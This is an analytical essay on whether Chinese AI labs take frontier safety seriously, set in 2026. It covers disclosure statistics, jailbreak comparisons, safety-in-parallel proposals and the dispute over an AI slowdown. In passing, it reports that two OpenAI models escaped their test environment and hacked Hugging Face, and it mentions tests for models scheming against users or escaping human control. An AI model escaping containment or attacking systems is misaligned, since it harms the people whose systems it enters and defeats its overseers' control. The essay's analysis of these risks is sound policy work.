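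The first results of 2026 covered AI agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT invited companies to register for a further round in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publish the results. The announced categories covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia could not tell when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks. Other state bodies showed no obvious urgency to do so either. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described another state-led benchmark that July, aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

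### Thirty-one results from 857 releases

CAICT's ratings record an outside tester's findings and don't show what the labs themselves do. The largest count of the labs' own published results comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the figures from Reuters. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 releases, and in nine of those cases the result was available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

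Of the releases, 3.6% had a matched result, 1.1% had one in time for launch, and 94.9% had nothing. The other 13 releases presumably disclosed something, but not a result for that model. Only nine of the 31 results (29%) were available when people first decided whether to use the model. The rest came later, when an open-weight model would already have been on other people's computers.

The count makes the labs look worse than they are in some ways. The total averages about 95 releases per company, so it almost certainly includes many sizes and variants of the same model. A lab that released a model in eight sizes and tested only the largest, which is the sensible one to test for dangerous abilities, would score one out of eight. The total also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone expected a company to publish safety tests.

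The rate is low even after allowing for these problems. If half of the 857 releases were too old or too minor to need a test, and all 31 results came from the other half, the rate would still be only about 7%. It would reach 50% only if no more than 62 releases needed a test. Some of the published "safety" results may also have nothing to do with frontier risks, in which case the relevant count is below 31.

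Concordia counted companies instead of models and got a more favorable result. According to Labenz, it found that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation along with a model, though not for every release. The two counts can both be right, because about half of the big companies have published such results at some point but almost none do so routinely.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable count of American releases to set beside the 3.6% figure. The American share would probably be below 100%, because American companies also release small models and minor updates with little documentation. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies individually. The institute credits Anthropic with solid tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their users.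 It finds that all the leading American companies have published fuller safety frameworks, but says these have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI and grades strictly. Its grades support Sheehan's ranking of the two countries, but not the idea that the American standard is high.

### Not publishing and not testing

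SemiAnalysis counted publications, whereas Sheehan was talking about tests, and a lab can test a model thoroughly without publishing anything. The press report about DeepSeek's internal testing suggests that this happens. Zhipu may be another case. CAISI noted that Zhipu reported no results of its own on hacking benchmarks for GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Yet Zhipu has said that it uses a NetEase service to test for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can't tell whether Zhipu knew how good the model was at hacking and kept quiet, or didn't test it very thoroughly.

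So not all of the 813 models released without published test results went untested. But unpublished testing deserves little credit, because it could be anything from months of work by specialists to an afternoon of asking offensive questions. Outsiders can look for gaps in a published report, as the Future of Life Institute does with American ones. Zhipu and the other companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 agreed to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its commitments, and Labenz reported the same failure to publish a year later. He noted as a parallel that Anthropic had dropped the hard if-then commitments from its own safety policy. Shanghai AI Lab did publish a framework, with Concordia, along with results from its own frontier tests.

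The best evidence that a Chinese company has acted on a frontier risk comes from Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The decision is much harder to dismiss as talk than a signature on a declaration, because Moonshot must have measured the model's hacking ability, and it accepted a worse score on a skill that security customers would pay for.

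The size of the cut is less impressive. The previous Kimi model scored 33% on the same test. The new one gained 48 points and would have gained 57.5 without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. The weights went online on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and anyone with the skill and computing power can now try to train the missing material back in.

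Other companies also acted on safety that autumn. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Tencent's 81-page report on its Hy4 model was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include outside tests for frontier risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Zhipu did security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Thorbecke is a columnist making a hopeful case, and she slightly overstates the earlier record when she writes that a published safety report "accompanied" 3.6% of releases, since only nine releases had results by launch. But the companies' actions are specific, and most came too late for SemiAnalysis to count and well after Sheehan's remark in May, so his "nowhere near" may already be a little out of date. One autumn doesn't show that such work is routine, though, and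 the test will be whether Tencent does the same for its next model.

### How much of the American lead belongs to two companies

Labenz accepts that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, but he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the difference. Without those two, he says, the other American companies would have only "a pretty slim edge" over the Chinese. He cites Concordia's comparison of 47 models and work by Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its makers told it to refuse. Labenz paid for his own trip, but Anthropic's Claude sponsored the episode, which is a possible conflict of interest because his conclusion favors Anthropic.

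The Concordia chart he found most useful plots each model's ability against its safety, following Zhou Bowen's idea of a "45-degree line" along which the two should rise together. Closed models sit on the line or a bit above it, and open-weight models mostly fall below. Because the closed models are mostly American and the open ones mostly Chinese, the chart doesn't quite show what he needs. It can't separate the effect of how Chinese labs work from the effect of releasing weights openly. By itself, it also doesn't show where Google or xAI would land without their two neighbours.

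*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarizes Concordia's earlier report, for the third quarter of 2025, on models from 15 developers around the world. On one measure of safeguards, 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 and 20% scored below 60. Across all the tests, only the Claude and GPT families consistently stayed above 80. This confirms the first half of Labenz's argument, that Anthropic and OpenAI stand apart from everyone else, including other American labs. It doesn't confirm the second half, because a model can score below 80 and still be well ahead of a Chinese rival. Gleave's ranking is some evidence against the second half, because he found Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok easier to jailbreak than the top two, and Chinese models easier still. Concordia's scores are also a year old. Its main finding for the first quarter of 2026, reported in AI Safety in China,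 was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

These results measure how models behave, not how carefully labs tested them. A lab could test at length, learn that its model is easy to jailbreak and release it anyway. Still, the comparison is a problem for Sheehan's explanation. Google, Meta and xAI have operated under the same light American regulation as OpenAI and Anthropic. If light regulation were enough to produce voluntary safety work, the five should look more alike than they do. The Future of Life Institute's summer index points to legal deadlines as a different influence, since the American companies published their fuller frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Those rules covered frontier risks. China's compulsory checks mostly cover other things, and that probably matters more than their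 number.

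## What the writers say American accounts get wrong

American politicians still answer proposals for AI rules by pointing to China. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that America couldn't halt AI development without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the *Global Times*, cites Reuters for the remarks. The risk of losing an edge to China doesn't show that companies can regulate themselves, because a government can make them test their models without halting development. The four writers each dispute part of the view of China behind such remarks, but only some of their arguments bear on whether America could slow down.

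### Ding on how far behind China was

Ding's complaint, from his 2023 interview, is the oldest. He traced Americans' habit of overestimating Chinese AI to China's 2017 national plan, which many observers took as proof that China already led the field. Each new Chinese model then set off the same reaction. His example was Wu Dao 2.0, which Americans treated as a sign of bigger and faster AI from China. Its makers released no paper and gave the public no way to use it, and by 2023 nobody talked about it. He and a co-author had reviewed 26 Chinese language models and found none trained with anything like the human feedback that separated ChatGPT from GPT-3, though he said he might have missed some.

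The interview is about how good Chinese AI was. Ding connected this to regulation in "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", a June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay he wrote with Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and Jenny Xiao. They argued that America could regulate AI without falling behind, since China was in no position to overtake it.

That premise is much weaker now. In his July 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Schneider said that after ChatGPT came out the gap was 18 months, then nine, then twelve, and most recently five or six. The first draft of Trump's testing order called for 90 days with each model before release, which is a sixth of an 18-month lead but half of a six-month one. The version he signed calls for 30 days, or a sixth of a six-month lead. Even that fraction overstates the delay, because a company can build its next model while testers check the last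 one. So the lead is still long enough to allow light testing, but Ding's 2023 figures are no longer a reason to think so.

Some of his other forecasts also look wrong now. He expected Chinese chatbot companies to find censorship rules very hard to meet, and he said the benefits of open source weren't available to them. Chinese labs now give away some of the strongest models in the world. His argument about spreading technology through an economy has held up better, or at least the release of good models hasn't refuted it, since a country can be six months behind on models and much further behind in the number of ordinary engineers who can adapt them for practical use. As a rough measure of that number, he had counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, and found about 400 in America and about 100 in China.

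### Sheehan on rules, Xi and winning

Sheehan's argument for regulation doesn't depend on China being behind. In June 2026, he pointed out that China had had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and had largely caught up with the United States in the same period. The rules did hurt companies at first, before the leading labs caught up. After the 2023 regulation on generative AI, some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on public chatbots and turned to industrial uses, much as Ding had predicted.

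Sheehan says regulation didn't cause this. He gives most of the credit to China's researchers and the engineering resources of its big technology companies, and some to how officials wrote the rules. They issued narrow regulations quickly, left details to technical standards, and learned from years of meetings with companies. In 2022 they had only a crude understanding of the algorithms they were regulating.

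The comparison is limited because nobody knows how fast China would have moved without the rules. China was also following a path that American labs had already found, which is easier than finding one. Most importantly, the Chinese rules require checks on data and models before a public release but don't limit how fast a lab may train its next model. Sheehan's example is a good answer to Trump's stated reason for cancelling the first order, since that order was far less demanding of companies than Chinese rules are, but it doesn't show what would be lost in a real slowdown.

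He also disputes the idea that Xi Jinping directs the labs in detail. Logogram borrows his phrase "world of ideas" for the scholars and other thinkers who shape Chinese policy before it reaches the top leadership. It adds that Chinese companies work under state pressure but don't take all their orders from the state. The history of open-weight models fits this view. Schneider told his Council on Foreign Relations host, Sebastian Mallaby, that Chinese labs first gave their models away because nobody would have tried them otherwise. Xi endorsed openness in a major speech only in July 2026, years after the labs had started.

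This corrects a common mistake, but it isn't reassuring. If labs set their own course and Beijing approves it later, they could race on their own initiative while officials are still deciding. A leader who doesn't manage the labs day to day can still stop them when he wants to, and that power matters more for a slowdown than who first had the idea.

Sheehan's third point is about what either country would gain by winning the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if China reaches superintelligence first, it could disable America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan told Thompson that specialists in nuclear security find this idea very hard to support. If they are right, a country could survive coming second, and slowing down is less risky. But even a temporary advantage can do a lot of damage, since a government with a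 six-month lead in hacking could use it before its rival caught up.

### Safety in parallel

In July 2026, Sheehan proposed an approach for the two governments called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own models because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. They would also talk, so that each could learn about the other's testing methods and safeguards. Binding agreements would be a bonus, but he thinks enforceable ones are probably out of reach for now.

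Shared testing methods could also help a rival build better AI, so Sheehan would weigh that effect against the gain in safety. If a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would want even an adversary to adopt it. Where the technical details are too sensitive, the two sides could discuss broader approaches to testing.

His case for talking doesn't depend on trust. He thinks a dialogue will show whether Chinese officials have thought seriously about a danger they claim to test for. An official who has never worked on a test for dangerous biological knowledge will struggle with the third or fourth question about how it works. The Americans would gain confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions, and would combine that with a judgement of its interests to predict what it might do. He admits that officials may understand a risk and still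 not act on it. Talks also give less direct evidence about the labs, since the officials taking part don't decide when a model is ready.

A more serious difficulty is that Sheehan accepts the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best for itself by pressing on, whatever the other does. Safety in parallel relies on steps that each side would take regardless of the other. These two claims are compatible only if they apply to different steps. Testing a model for hacking ability is worth doing alone, because a model that got out of control would probably hurt its own country first. But giving up months of development isn't worth doing alone if the rival keeps building during that time. So safety in parallel can support testing, but it gives neither side a reason to slow down. Sheehan comes close to conceding this when he writes that his approach might well prove insufficient, depending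 on where the technology goes.

The governments have since taken up part of the idea. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, though Lee notes that neither agreed to slow anything down. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they would do "some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs says China's record of that meeting is short and adds little detail. It is not yet public whether either side's officials have learned anything about the other's testing.

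### Xu on open and closed models

Xu complains that Americans sort AI by nationality when the more important divide is between open and closed models. On this view, DeepSeek's breakthrough was less a victory for China over America than for open source over the closed approach of companies such as OpenAI. His interview with ChinaTalk also covered the tension between open-source cosmopolitanism and nationalism at DeepSeek and among Chinese technologists, so the two divides were not completely separate.

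An incident in July 2026 shows what he means. Two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. According to Schneider, people there first thought the attackers were Chinese and called the FBI. Hugging Face then used a Chinese model to work out what had happened. These events are hard to reconcile with a view of AI as an American team and a Chinese team.

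The strongest reply is that nobody can recall a model's weights after release, and its safeguards can be removed. Xi has called for AI to be safe and controllable, but with open weights, as Mallaby put it, "There ain't going to be no off switch." This objection accepts Xu's way of dividing the field but counts against the side he prefers, because a dangerous open-weight model is as dangerous from California as from Beijing. Nationality still matters when somebody has to prevent a release, because Washington has no authority over a lab in Beijing. The staff writers on ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* were unsure enough whether Beijing has any mechanism to catch such a model in time that they made the question a topic of the episode.

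Xu is also a technology investor who has publicly invested in cloud computing. Cloud companies are paid to run open models for customers, while the labs that give those models away earn little from them. Xu therefore has a financial reason to hope that open models win, though that doesn't make him wrong about the divide.

### Schneider on chips and belief

Schneider thinks Americans focus on the wrong measure. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he said the gap between the best models matters less in the long run than computing power, which determines how much AI a country can use. ChinaTalk estimates that the rest of the world has 10 to 13 times as much computing power as China, and Schneider expects that ratio to last for the next five years. America's own lead must be somewhat smaller, because the estimate includes every country outside China.

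Schneider concluded from this that even with equally good models, China's Ministry of State Security would have far fewer chips to run them on and could attempt fewer attacks. Better American models could also find and fix software flaws before Chinese models could exploit them. Mallaby objected that an attacker has to succeed only once, that the banks needing protection are all over the world, and that software patches can't protect people in a shopping mall from a bioweapon. Schneider said he had no good answer on biology and suggested Mallaby invite another guest to discuss it. His argument works reasonably well for hacking, the risk he knows best, and he was sensible not to extend it to biology.

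Schneider is the least reassuring of the four on whether China takes the danger seriously, and citing him for the view that Chinese concern is underrated misrepresents him. He said the Chinese "still don't really believe it" and see AI as a normal technology with a lot of growth in it. He also said that until 2025 the authorities treated the labs with something like benign neglect, provided the models didn't talk about Tiananmen.

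He thinks the government could change its mind very quickly. Nobody reading White House emails in March 2026, he said, would have guessed how the administration would react to Mythos in April, and Beijing went from dismissing COVID to locking down just as fast. He gave a 30 percent chance that safety methods will have improved enough to prevent an alarming incident with a Chinese model. In the other 70 percent of cases, he expects something like the Hugging Face break-in to happen in China and the state to respond. He would wait to seek a deal, because it is much easier to reach one when both sides already agree on the problem.

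He made these numbers up on the spot and didn't claim otherwise. The weak point is the assumption that the first bad incident will be small. If it involves an open-weight model already in circulation, it will be too late by the time Beijing suddenly changes its mind.

### What Chinese labs are trying to build

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics disputes the view that Chinese labs are practical firms with little interest in artificial general intelligence, though he told Thompson that he is an outlier on this. DeepSeek and Moonshot name general intelligence as their goal, and other companies talk on earnings calls about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He says the labs see themselves as fast followers, expect the Americans to deal with the hard problems of alignment and security, and think they can use the results.

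The first half of this has become easier to believe. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to building general intelligence. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies believe in general intelligence but not yet in superintelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds, however, that Chinese researchers tend to expect general intelligence to come slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, rather than from a sudden explosion in software. None of this contradicts what Sheehan and Schneider say about China's political leaders, because a government can regard AI as a tool for industry while its labs pursue general intelligence.

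The second half of Chorzempa's argument is the strongest objection to expecting labs to act on frontier risks. A lab that counts on American safety work has little reason to do much of its own, which would help explain why Chinese companies publish so few safety results. Such a lab can easily adopt published training methods, but it can't apply customer monitoring to open-weight models.

The idea that Chinese labs are fast followers both weakens and supports the race objection. If they depend on American advances, an American slowdown would also slow them, at least once they had caught up and had nobody left to copy. But people who make the race objection fear that Chinese labs will catch up.

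### The slowdown dispute

The argument intensified on 12 September 2026, when the head of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued its goal with a persistence that would be catastrophic in a more capable system. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

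He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Training would continue at a slower pace. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling.

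The China passages address a different question from the one Sheehan and Ding study. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Even if a Chinese lab ran every frontier test and published the results on time, Anthropic would still not want the Chinese Communist Party to have the best AI. This concern about power doesn't depend on whether Chinese scientists worry about catastrophe, and it isn't evidence that they don't.

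Amodei and Sheehan are closer on policy than the quarrel over the essay suggests. In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated his third step as working with China on safety while keeping the export controls, and he applauded the new channel for reporting incidents. Sheehan also insists that America shouldn't trade chips for safety promises, and he would walk away from a dialogue if that trade were all Chinese officials wanted.

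Beijing replied quickly. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that, besides the foreign ministry's charge of "fearmongering", the commerce ministry called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both criticisms are fair, but neither addresses whether AI is becoming dangerous.

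In fact the same newspaper treated the danger as real that week. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported Chinese experts' view that even the winner of a race couldn't escape AI's risks. The "fearmongering" in that headline is about China, not AI. The *Global Times* has its own reasons to present China as the cooperative party, but it acknowledged the risks when it could easily have dismissed them.

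The timing supports the same reading. Sheehan and Zhuang note that OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had all said in June and July that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media covered some of this, and officials did not object. They responded within days when Amodei's essay combined the proposal with tighter export controls and a warning about the Communist Party. The essay was also more detailed and much more prominent than the earlier statements, so its passages on China may not explain the whole difference in the official response, though they probably explain most of its tone. Sheehan and Zhuang found that in the wider Chinese technical and policy community, some sceptics doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown could work, which is roughly how Americans reacted too.

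In her September essay, ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang explains where the doubts about American motives come from. She once described Amodei's position to a well-travelled Chinese man who works closely with AI researchers. Amodei believes in liberal democracy and thinks AI will bring enormous national power, so he wants democracies to have it first. The man was baffled and asked whether there was really nothing else to it. Zhang argues that analysts in Beijing look for the financial or political interest behind American warnings and miss how sincerely Americans hold them. Chinese engineers, by contrast, thought they shared a project with their American colleagues, and are now furious to find that some of those colleagues believe they are fighting a new Cold War.

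Her main example is a post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, which appeared the day after Amodei's essay. Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent. Commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported Liu, and some called talk of major AI risks alarmist. One viral post and its admirers are a poor sample of Chinese researchers, and people who disagreed had good reason to keep quiet. Still, Zhang identifies a real danger in mixing warnings about AI with arguments for containing China. Engineers who decide that the warnings are a cover for containment have an excuse to ignore them, including the true ones.

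The clearest rejection of a slowdown so far came after Sheehan and Zhuang had published. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Wen Gao, the scientist who co-wrote the 2021 paper about a catastrophic default outcome, said that "Development is paramount" and that China shouldn't restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the remarks from the *South China Morning Post*. Gao advises the state on AI strategy, so his remarks are a serious problem for anyone who hopes "skepticism" will turn into agreement. They are less of a problem for Sheehan and Zhuang's finding, since the two never said that most of the community favoured a slowdown. Gao also said that regulation should make AI systems trustworthy instead of holding the technology back, which leaves room for frontier testing.
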